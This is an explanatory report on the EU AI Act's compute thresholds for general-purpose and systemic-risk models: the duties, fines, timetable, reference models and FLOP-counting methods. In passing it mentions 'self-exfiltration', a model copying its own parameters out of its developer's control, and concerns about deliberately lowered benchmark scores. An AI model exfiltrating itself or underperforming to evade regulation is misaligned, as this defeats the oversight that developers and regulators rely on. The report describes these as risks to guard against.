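# How the European Commission uses training compute to define general-purpose and systemic-risk AI models

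## The AI Act's two levels of duties for model developers

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has begun to apply in stages. Most of the Act concerns finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a company's duties there depend on the product's use. Chapter V concerns the developers of the large models on which other companies build such products. The original 2021 proposal by the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no such chapter. The Council and the European Parliament added it during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

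Chapter V of the AI Act sets two levels of duties. Every company that places a "general-purpose AI model" on the EU market must document the model and have a copyright policy. If the model carries "systemic risk", the company must also test it for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. To decide which duties apply, the Commission looks mainly at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It treats more than 10^23 operations as a sign of a general-purpose model, provided that the model can also generate language, images or video. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk.

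### Models, training and FLOP

An AI model is in practice a large file of numbers, called parameters, together with the rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. The European Commission explains in an FAQ on the Act that a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model.

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose model is one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. This definition applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

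Developers make a model by training it. They feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, and adjust the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, over and over. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of steps. (FLOP is an amount. Chip makers use the almost identical FLOPS for a speed, operations per second.)

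The European Commission uses training compute largely because it is convenient. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret Chapter V of the AI Act, note in Section 2.1 that training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A single figure can therefore reflect both model size and the amount of data, and developers can estimate it without much trouble. The Commission also calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

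Training usually happens in stages. Pre-training is the large initial run, on a huge body of data, that gives the model its general abilities. For a language model, it consists mostly of predicting the next piece of a text. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training that makes the model better at a particular job or at following instructions. In Section 2.2 of the guidelines, the Commission starts a model's "lifecycle" at the large pre-training run and treats everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as work on the same model. So a company does not take on a new set of duties with each fine-tuned version, but its existing duties continue after release, and it has to keep the documentation current throughout the lifecycle.

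The 10^25 threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 threshold. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 400,000 years to complete 10^23 operations and about 40 million years to complete 10^25. The European Commission has estimated that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions. At the time of that estimate, it counted only "a handful of companies" as developers of systemic-risk models.

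### Duties for every general-purpose model

The basic duties are in Articles 53 and 54. *Article 53* requires a provider to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider has to share this documentation only if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model developers, asks for it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the documentation must also describe the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy consumption.

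The provider must give other documentation, without being asked, to companies that want to build the model into their own products. These companies need to know what the model can and cannot do to meet their own duties under the Act. The documentation must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the technical requirements for integration and some account of where the training data came from. The provider may protect its trade secrets, which leaves some room for argument over how much it must disclose.

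Article 53 also covers the model's training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect cases where rightsholders have reserved their rights. It must also write a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. This summary is the only document that Article 53 requires a provider to publish.

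Article 54 requires providers outside the EU, including American and Chinese developers, to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there. Providers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from this duty and from the documentation duties. Apart from the copyright policy, which affects what data a developer may collect, the basic level consists of recording information and passing it on, so a provider can comply without making its model any safer.

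### Added duties for systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act ties "systemic risk" to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The European Commission also counted loss of control over a model among these risks in its announcement of the guidelines, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

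Providers of models with systemic risk must meet the obligations in Articles 53 and 54 as well as those in Article 55. Under Article 55, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from developing, selling or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

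The Commission reads the duty to report incidents broadly. Section 5.2 of the guidelines includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control. Under Section 2.2, risk assessment is continuous, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The work under Article 55 lasts as long as the model is in use, whereas a provider can finish the summary of its training content and file it. A company that passes 10^25 floating-point operations therefore needs testers and security staff for the long term, while a smaller developer might manage with a careful record-keeper and a copyright lawyer.

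At either level, a provider can demonstrate compliance by adhering to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts delivered to the Commission on 10 July 2025. A provider that does not adhere to the code must explain why its measures are adequate, and the Commission warns in Section 5.1 of the guidelines that it may send such providers more requests for information and for access to their models. Complying with harmonised European standards would offer stronger legal protection because it brings a presumption of conformity, but no such standards exist for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for any as of October 2026.

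### What a company risks

A developer whose model falls below the general-purpose threshold has no duties under Chapter V. Once a model crosses that threshold, its developer must meet all the basic duties under the AI Office's supervision. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must also notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, and it loses any open-source exemption it had.

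The maximum fine is the same at both levels, but providers of models above the 10^25 threshold have more duties they can be fined for breaching. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, and it is largest relative to turnover for the smallest providers. The maximum is €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, while for a start-up with a turnover of €20 million it is €15 million, or three quarters of that turnover.

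These amounts are maximums. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, hear the provider before deciding, and weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement. It can fine a provider whose documentation and risk assessments are in order if the provider ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses to let the Commission evaluate the model. If a provider challenges its fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Court may cancel, reduce or raise it.

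The Commission can also require a provider to mitigate a risk or recall its model from the market. Losing European customers could easily cost a large developer more than the fine.

### The legal standing of the two numbers

The 10^25 threshold is set in the Act itself. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still provides that a model trained with more than this amount of computation "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but the heavier duties apply until it succeeds. To change the threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects. Announcing a new interpretation of the Act is not enough.

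The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act itself. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says only that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. In Section 2.1 of the guidelines, the Commission converted that description into an amount of training compute, ten times the amount it had suggested in its consultation, and called it an "indicative criterion". The Commission's announcement left out that qualification and described a model above the figure, with the right kinds of output, as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, however, a model above 10^23 is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable.

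A company that stops training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold, has a good argument that its model is not general-purpose, but it has no legal safe harbour, because the Act's test is still generality and competence. A company at 2 × 10^23 FLOP may contest the label by arguing directly from Article 3(63), without having to overturn a number set in the Act.

In Section 1 of the guidelines, the Commission states that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers still cannot ignore them, because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and has said that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees with the Commission's compute figure will therefore get a letter from the AI Office applying it long before any court rules on the question, if one ever does.

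### The timetable

The European Commission consulted on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025, announcing the consultation in a press release, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Hundreds of companies, researchers and other interested parties responded. The Commission also took advice from a pool of experts at its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. It presented a draft to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives, on 30 June and published the guidelines on 18 July. The duties began to apply on 2 August, so developers had fifteen days' notice of the final compute figure.

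In practice, providers had longer to comply, because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules, including through fines, started only on 2 August 2026. The Commission stated in its guidelines that the duties still applied during the year before then, and it could already designate models as carrying systemic risk. But it promised to cooperate with providers, and to treat those who had signed the code of practice but not yet fulfilled all of it as acting in good faith.

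Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, it applies this deadline to an older model "throughout its entire lifecycle". A provider that keeps updating a model from early 2025 therefore appears to keep the later deadline, while a competitor that began a new pre-training run and released the result in September 2025 had to comply at once. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them to undo past choices where that is impossible, or reconstruct information about training data where this would take disproportionate effort, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps.

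In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, chiefly to postpone the rules for high-risk products. It did not postpone the rules for model developers. The Commission's consolidated text shows no amendments to Articles 51, 53 or 101. The enforcement powers took effect on schedule, as reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

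On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He has a commercial interest in companies taking the rules seriously, but he also saw the change at first hand, and he describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

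### Whether the Commission has revised the guidelines

*EU AI Act News* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown dated 30 July 2026, gives the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2026 in one paragraph and 28 April 2026 in another. If either date were right, there would be a new edition, possibly with new thresholds.

This is almost certainly a slip. The day, 18 July, is correct, but the year is wrong. The note describes the same content as the 2025 text, including the 10^23 figure and the 2026 and 2027 deadlines, and mentions no change from an earlier version. The Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists no April edition, only one dated 18 July 2025 and available in all 24 official languages.

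In Section 6 of the guidelines, the Commission commits to reviewing them as soon as experience, changes in technology or a ruling of the Court makes this necessary, but it sets no date. It may amend or withdraw them, so a developer's model could move above or below the general-purpose threshold without any change in the law.

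## The line for a general-purpose model: from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality" and competence, and a developer cannot look up either of these. Recital 98 comes closest to giving a number, a billion parameters, but it pairs this with training on "a large amount of data" using self-supervision at scale, and does not specify how much data is large. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a language model predicts the next word of a text.

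In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (the consultation paper) gave a first answer to the question of which models count as general-purpose. The AI Office considered listing qualifying tasks but rejected the idea because general-purpose models have too many possible uses. It accepted that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models, might help in some cases, but found them "still too immature" to classify models reliably. It also wanted a criterion that companies could easily apply themselves, since many, including small ones, have to find out whether they have any duties.

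Training compute met that last requirement and reflected both of the factors in recital 98, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The AI Office called compute "currently the best metric for legal certainty", which is a claim about convenience more than generality. The European Commission kept the approach in Section 2.1 of the final guidelines and added in a footnote that it may consider benchmarks later.

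Combining parameters and data into a single compute figure changes the test, though. Recital 98 sets a minimum number of parameters and a compute threshold does not, so a very small model trained on enough data can pass while a larger one trained on less fails. The threshold also implies how much data counts as "a large amount". A model with exactly one billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion, so when the Commission raised the threshold between April and July, it in effect required ten times as much data for a model of that size.

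### The models behind the numbers

Both figures rest on short lists of existing models with very roughly a billion parameters. The AI Office used four, in Annex A.1 of the consultation paper, and the European Commission used eight, in Annex A.3 of the guidelines. Neither list gives names. Two models appear on both, so there are ten in all. (The A100 and H100 are NVIDIA chips.)

| Type of model | Parameters | Training data or chip time | April estimate (FLOP) | July estimate (FLOP) |
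|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 billion | 4,830 hours on A100s | 3 × 10^21 | dropped |
| Language | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | dropped |
| Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Image | 1 billion | 200,000 hours on A100s | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Language | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | not listed | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | not listed | 1.5 × 10^23 |
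| Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | not listed | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | not listed | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | not listed | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Language | 1 billion | 370,000 hours on H100s | not listed | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The training compute estimate for the image generator fell from 1.2 × 10^23 to 10^23 FLOP only because the Commission assumed in July that the chips had run at 50% of their top speed, whereas the AI Office had assumed 56%. A model must exceed 10^23 FLOP to meet the criterion, so such an assumption can determine whether a borderline model qualifies.

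The April threshold of 10^22 FLOP was reasonable given the models listed in April, since the two language models nearest to one billion parameters took 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission explains the tenfold rise to 10^23 in a single footnote to Section 2.1. It judged several of the April examples below 10^23 "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope of the AI Act" because non-commercial groups, such as academic teams and research non-profits, had trained them purely for research.

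One of these models is the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a set of models for studying how language models change with training and size. *Pythia* (2023) gives 4,830 hours on 40GB A100s for this version, exactly as in the consultation paper. The other is very probably TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. *TinyLlama* (2024) thanks Singapore's education ministry, its National Research Foundation and its national supercomputing centre in the acknowledgements.

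Without those two, the remaining pair, at 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, are on either side of 10^23, so the removal alone is enough to produce the new line. The six models the Commission then added are all above it.

The Commission's reason has some merit. The Act applies only to models placed on the market, and some developers now train even tiny models on enormous amounts of text. If most models the rule will reach are like that, academic models are a poor guide. But the question in Annex A.3 is how much compute it takes to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data, and the answer does not depend on who trains it. TinyLlama's three trillion tokens are close to the 3.3 trillion used for the 3.8-billion-parameter model that the Commission kept. A higher line also benefits a company that sells a model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP just as much as a university that gives one away.

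The July list also has weaknesses. It covers only eight models, which the Commission describes as "widely used" without explaining how it chose them. Two of them had exactly 36 trillion tokens of training text, which suggests a common developer. The model with 2.6 billion parameters had 61 billion tokens, a small dataset compared with those of the other language models. The compute formula counts this as ten trillion tokens because the developer ran through the data 164 times.

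Only one of the seven language models has the one billion parameters that recital 98 mentions, and its compute figure is the least certain. The Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from the chip time. The description fits the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.2 family, which Meta trained on the same type of chip, according to NVIDIA's *Model Information*, a copy of Meta's documentation. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK* gives the size of the training data as up to nine trillion tokens. If the identification is right, the formula based on parameters and tokens gives about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a twelfth of the Commission's estimate and well below the 10^23 threshold. Meta also used the outputs of two much larger Llama models during training, and running those may account for some of the extra chip time. Still, the Commission uses this model to justify a threshold that the model does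 not clearly exceed.

The model with 3.8 billion parameters should count as general under recital 98 if 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data. However, its training compute of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP is a quarter below the Commission's line of 10^23. The model with 600 million parameters is too small for recital 98 to cover, but it is above the line because its developer used eleven times as much text. The Commission does not comment on either case. In practice, the provider of the larger model probably does not need to worry, though a company that built on the model and wanted its documentation could complain to the AI Office and cite the recital.

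Using compute for the lower line at all also fits poorly with advice from the Commission's own pool of outside experts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends such thresholds specifically for picking out the ten to twenty most advanced models. It advises against using them to track a particular level of capability, because better algorithms keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces. The lower line seems to be used in this way, since "significant generality" looks very much like a particular level of capability.

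### From a presumption to an indication

In April the AI Office proposed a rebuttable presumption that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, and was not if it was trained with less. In July the European Commission replaced this with an "indicative criterion", which a model's actual abilities can override in either direction, though only "exceptionally". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's side-by-side comparison of the two texts, records the same change.

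For most models, the two tests differ only in the compute threshold. For the rest, they also differ in who has to prove what. Under the April version, a provider above the line would have needed evidence that its model was narrow, and the AI Office would have needed evidence to reach a model below it. The later version's indication creates no such burden and only describes where the Commission will start. Providers above the line should still take the word "exceptionally" as a warning that exceptions will be rare, and those below should find it reassuring. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson said a model meeting the threshold would be "indicatively considered" general-purpose, and that companies should find it fairly easy to check. The check is easy, but whether its result settles the model's status depends on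 how ordinary the model is.

The exception is carelessly worded. The Commission writes that a "general-purpose AI model" that meets the criterion but lacks generality "is not a general-purpose AI model", where the first phrase evidently means any AI model. A more serious gap is that the Commission gives no example of a model that is below the line but still general. Its only example below the line is a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot do a wide range of tasks. A developer with a capable model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, perhaps one that learned from the outputs of a bigger model, has no example to compare it with.

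In April the AI Office gave an example of how a model outside the presumption, which covered text and images, could still count as general-purpose. The model was trained only on speech, but it qualified because benchmarks put it roughly level with text models. The Commission dropped the example in July, when it made speech part of the criterion.

### What the model has to generate

Compute alone cannot distinguish a chatbot from a chess program, so both versions of the test also include an output requirement. The April version required "text and/or images". The July version requires a model to generate language, as text or audio, or to generate images or video from a text prompt. The European Commission puts language first because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It acknowledges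 that image and video generators are usually narrower, but includes them because they can produce a wide range of visual content.

This brought in the developers of speech and video models, whom the April presumption had not covered. Kumar and Manning (2025) had noted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that it was unclear whether image and video generators such as Google DeepMind's Imagen and OpenAI's Sora would count as general-purpose. Since July, they have counted if they pass 10^23 FLOP of training compute and can do more than a narrow task.

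The Commission gives nine examples of models it considers out of scope. One is the text model at 10^22 FLOP. The other eight each use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the line, so only their output or breadth can exclude them. Models for playing chess or video games, and models of weather patterns or physical systems, don't meet the output criterion because they generate neither language nor pictures from text. A transcription model generates text and a model that reads text aloud generates speech, so both meet that criterion, but they are out of scope because each can competently do only one thing.

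A music generator that sings the user's lyrics produces speech, so it meets the criterion and would count as general-purpose without the exception. One that makes only instrumental music would presumably never meet the criterion. In its sound-effects example, the Commission describes a model that can produce some speech but can't stay coherent over a brief conversation. It classes this model as narrow, which is the closest the guidelines come to setting a quality standard for language.

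The two image tools do not fit the Commission's criterion. One increases the resolution of images and the other fills in damaged or missing parts. The Commission treats both as meeting the criterion because they can "generate images", but the criterion as written requires text-to-image generation, and neither example involves a text prompt. The resolution example comes from the April paper, where any image output was enough, and the Commission seems to have kept the reasoning after narrowing the criterion. Both tools are too narrow to count as general-purpose models anyway, but the inconsistency would matter to the developer of a versatile image-editing model that works without text prompts. Such a model would meet the criterion under the reasoning in the examples, but not under its wording.

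The Commission's July changes made it harder for developers of coding models to argue that their models are not general-purpose. In April the AI Office listed a model trained with 10^23 FLOP only on code among its out-of-scope examples. The model would be presumed general-purpose, but its provider could rebut the presumption because coding is "a narrow set of tasks". In July the Commission left this example out and added a footnote that "text" includes code. A code-only model above 10^23 FLOP therefore meets the criterion, and its provider has to argue for an exception without an example to cite. That argument is still available because the Commission has not called coding a wide range of tasks, but the removal of the example probably reflects a change of mind.

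Other critics think that the output rule catches too little. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine a family of protein-design models. The training compute they cite, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, is plausible only for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and would put that version at about ten times the 10^23 threshold. But ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins and generates no human language. The Commission appears to mean human language when it refers to language. Qureshi and colleagues infer this from its references to speech and communication, and its example about "physical systems" supports the same reading.

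They see a dangerous gap here. A protein model might help someone design a pathogen, yet only a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk under the Act, so the developer has no duty under Chapter V to assess that danger. They also point out that Annex XIII to the Act, which lists criteria for deciding whether a model carries systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which would be odd if biological models could never be assessed under those criteria.

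Qureshi and colleagues are probably right about the guidelines, but their argument about the Act is weaker. ESM3 can perform many tasks, but all of them involve proteins, and the Act does not specify whether breadth within one field counts as "significant generality". Qureshi and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much such tools increase the risk of a biological attack. The Commission could still classify a protein model as general-purpose under the exception for general models that do not meet the criterion, although its chess and weather examples suggest that it does not intend to.

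### What respondents asked for

The AI Office asked respondents whether training compute was the best metric available, whether 10^22 was a reasonable line, and which other models should be able to escape the presumption. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, accepted the 10^22 line but not compute as the metric. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), AFME asked the Commission to also consider a model's architecture, such as how many kinds of input it takes, and the range of its tasks. It also asked for well-defined regulated uses, such as credit assessment, to be kept out of the presumption. The Commission set the line at 10^23, ten times higher than the one AFME had called sufficient. It gave no example about credit, though a model that only assesses credit would surely count as narrow.

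FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit institute for scientific information, rejected both. According to its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), outsiders often cannot find out how many tokens a developer used, and developers will tune their models to stay just under any line the Commission draws. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a larger model's outputs (distillation), and it was unclear whether the larger model's compute would count. Using an unconfirmed figure of eight billion parameters for OpenAI's o4-mini, FIZ Karlsruhe also calculates that the model would need at least 400 billion training tokens to reach the April line. This example does not support its objection, because every language model in the annexes with a stated token count was trained on trillions.

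FIZ Karlsruhe would have preferred that providers assess the risks of their own models, as they do under data-protection law, or that the Commission use industry benchmarks. It argued that developers already advertise their benchmark scores, and that a developer who deliberately scored badly to avoid regulation would put off customers. If the Commission had to use compute, FIZ Karlsruhe wanted two thresholds, with a case-by-case assessment for models in between. The Commission adopted none of these proposals, although the footnote mentions using benchmarks in the future.

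FIZ Karlsruhe also accused the AI Office of contradicting itself by saying that nobody can list the tasks that make a model general, then exempting models for doing too few of them. The July text takes the same approach. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because a transcription tool is clearly narrow even without a complete list of what a general model does. It has some force for code, where somebody has to decide whether one large field is a narrow set of tasks.

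The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to using any quantitative threshold. BSA (2025) called it "arbitrary" and warned that the Commission's repeated revisions make it hard for smaller companies to plan. It asked for a qualitative test of whether a model's core capabilities pose significant risk. Both this test and the risk assessment that FIZ Karlsruhe wanted would suit the heavier duties better than the basic ones, since Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its breadth and does not mention risk.

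*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response in the German parliament's lobby register, was more accommodating. It accepted the use of compute for now, partly because developers have to track it anyway to calculate their energy consumption, but proposed letting providers choose a capability test instead. The Commission kept compute and did not add that option, though a provider can use evaluation results to argue that its model is an exception.

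None of these four asked for 10^23. AFME was content with 10^22, and FIZ Karlsruhe worried that capable models would escape the definition, which a higher threshold makes more likely. Hundreds of others responded, and some of them may well have wanted 10^23. But the only reason the Commission gives for the change is the make-up of the list of reference models.

In different ways, all four wanted the Commission to look at what a model can do. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing so. Burden and colleagues belonged to the expert pool whose work, the European Commission (2025) reports, informed the guidelines. Their method uses more than 16,000 test questions, each graded for the demands it makes in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative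 and logical reasoning. A model's score in each area is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. One simple rule is to average the scores and call a model general-purpose if the average passes a cut-off. Burden and colleagues tried cut-offs from 3 to 4.5 and left the choice to policymakers.

On these results, a capability test would be more lenient on developers than some might expect. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model averaged 1.61 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 2.30, so neither would count as general-purpose at any of those cut-offs. Even GPT-4o, at 3.90, falls just short of 4, the level that Burden and colleagues associate with models most experts would intuitively call general. The scores also support the complaint that size and compute are poor guides. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3.68, slightly more than a 90-billion-parameter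 Llama model.

At those cut-offs, a capability test could have exempted many developers whom the compute threshold still covers, but it would have been much more work. Evaluators need fixed testing conditions, and they have to guard against test questions leaking into the training data and developers deliberately lowering their models' scores. To compare the scores with human performance, they would also have to recruit human test-takers. With a compute threshold, a start-up that only wants to know whether it has to publish a summary of its training data can estimate its training compute in a minute by multiplying two numbers.

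## How training compute is counted

In Annex A.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission describes two methods for counting training compute. One multiplies two numbers, and the other starts from the developer's chips. A developer may use either, or a method of its own. The Commission had little earlier work to build on. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two open sets of guidelines for this kind of accounting, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and the other in the EU's draft.

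The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which computation to include is harder. For a model trained with close to 10^25 FLOP, that decision can determine whether it falls above or below the threshold.

### The two formulas

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed the chips reached. U is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or earlier results. Erben and colleagues say U is usually 20% to 60% for language models.

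The architecture-based method works from the design of the model. In its general form, it multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For many language models this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training compute is approximately 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. For each token, the forward pass takes about 2P operations, because the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4P, bringing the total to about 6P per token.

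In the consultation paper, the AI Office applied both methods to one open-weight model, very probably TinyLlama. The model has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, so the architecture-based estimate is 6 × 1.1 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^12, or 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP. For the hardware-based estimate, the AI Office started from the developers' statement that training on 300 billion tokens took 3,456 A100 chip-hours. The full run used ten times as many tokens and so took about 35,000 chip-hours, which makes N · L 1.26 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a top speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip and 56% utilisation, the estimate is 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 6% more than the first.

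Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also an open-weight model, is far larger. Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the architecture-based formula, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. They also report that Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. The Commission takes the H100's top speed as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Based on that figure, the training run would take about 136 days at 20% utilisation, 68 days at 40% and 45 days at 60%. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run could therefore misestimate the compute by a factor of three. The developer's estimate should be much more accurate because it has the training logs.

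The short formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. This omission makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B. About 95% of its training used passages of around 8,000 tokens, and the rest used passages of 131,000. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the short formula.

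The European Commission limits the formula to "large" models to avoid cases where the omission would matter. A footnote defines these as models with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This excludes almost no models, because even an input of a million tokens requires only well over 83,000 parameters, and modern language models have hundreds of millions or more. The Commission seems to have confused the number of parameters with the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. In a standard design, the ratio of omitted to counted computation is about the input length divided by twelve times the width, so the width should exceed one twelfth of the input length. A developer that trained mainly on very long documents could follow the footnote and still greatly undercount its training compute.

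All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips run roughly twice as fast when they work with numbers half as long, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers finishes sooner, but its count stays the same. It only has to set H to the chip's top speed for numbers of that length. Erben and colleagues discuss models whose parameters take only one bit each and suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. But they derived that figure from the energy each operation uses, whereas the Commission counts an addition the same as a multiplication, even though the addition uses less energy. The Commission does not say whether whole-number arithmetic, which is not floating-point, counts.

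### Models that use only some of their parameters

TinyLlama and Llama 3.1 405B are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have many parameters while doing relatively little computation per token, so it matters which parameters are counted in P.

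Suppose a hypothetical model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If P counts all the parameters, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the systemic-risk threshold. If P counts only the active parameters, it gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

In April the AI Office defined P as the parameters "active per forward pass". In July the European Commission defined it as the total number of parameters and limited the formula to "some dense" language models. A developer that uses the formula but overlooks the word "dense" would overstate the hypothetical model's compute fifteenfold and report a model that is far below the threshold.

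In July the Commission dropped a sentence that was convenient for developers of mixture-of-experts models, but it probably didn't mean to change the result. Under the general form of the method, a developer counts the operations in each pass, and idle parameters aren't used in any of them. The hardware-based method gives the same result, because chips do no work on experts that the model skips. Erben and colleagues also advise counting only active parameters. Developers of mixture-of-experts models therefore keep a large advantage. They can build a model with 600 billion parameters and stay well below a threshold that a dense model of that size, trained on the same text, would far exceed.

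### One count for each threshold

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses, set out in Annex A.1. For an ordinary model, the term covers only the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". To determine whether a model carries systemic risk, a developer must calculate the cumulative training compute, which also covers work such as generating training data.

The narrower count keeps some small developers' models below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a model with one billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Another of its models, with ten billion parameters, generated 5 trillion of those tokens. Generating tokens needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it took another 10^23 FLOP. The new model is just below the threshold on the narrow count, but at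 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP on the cumulative count.

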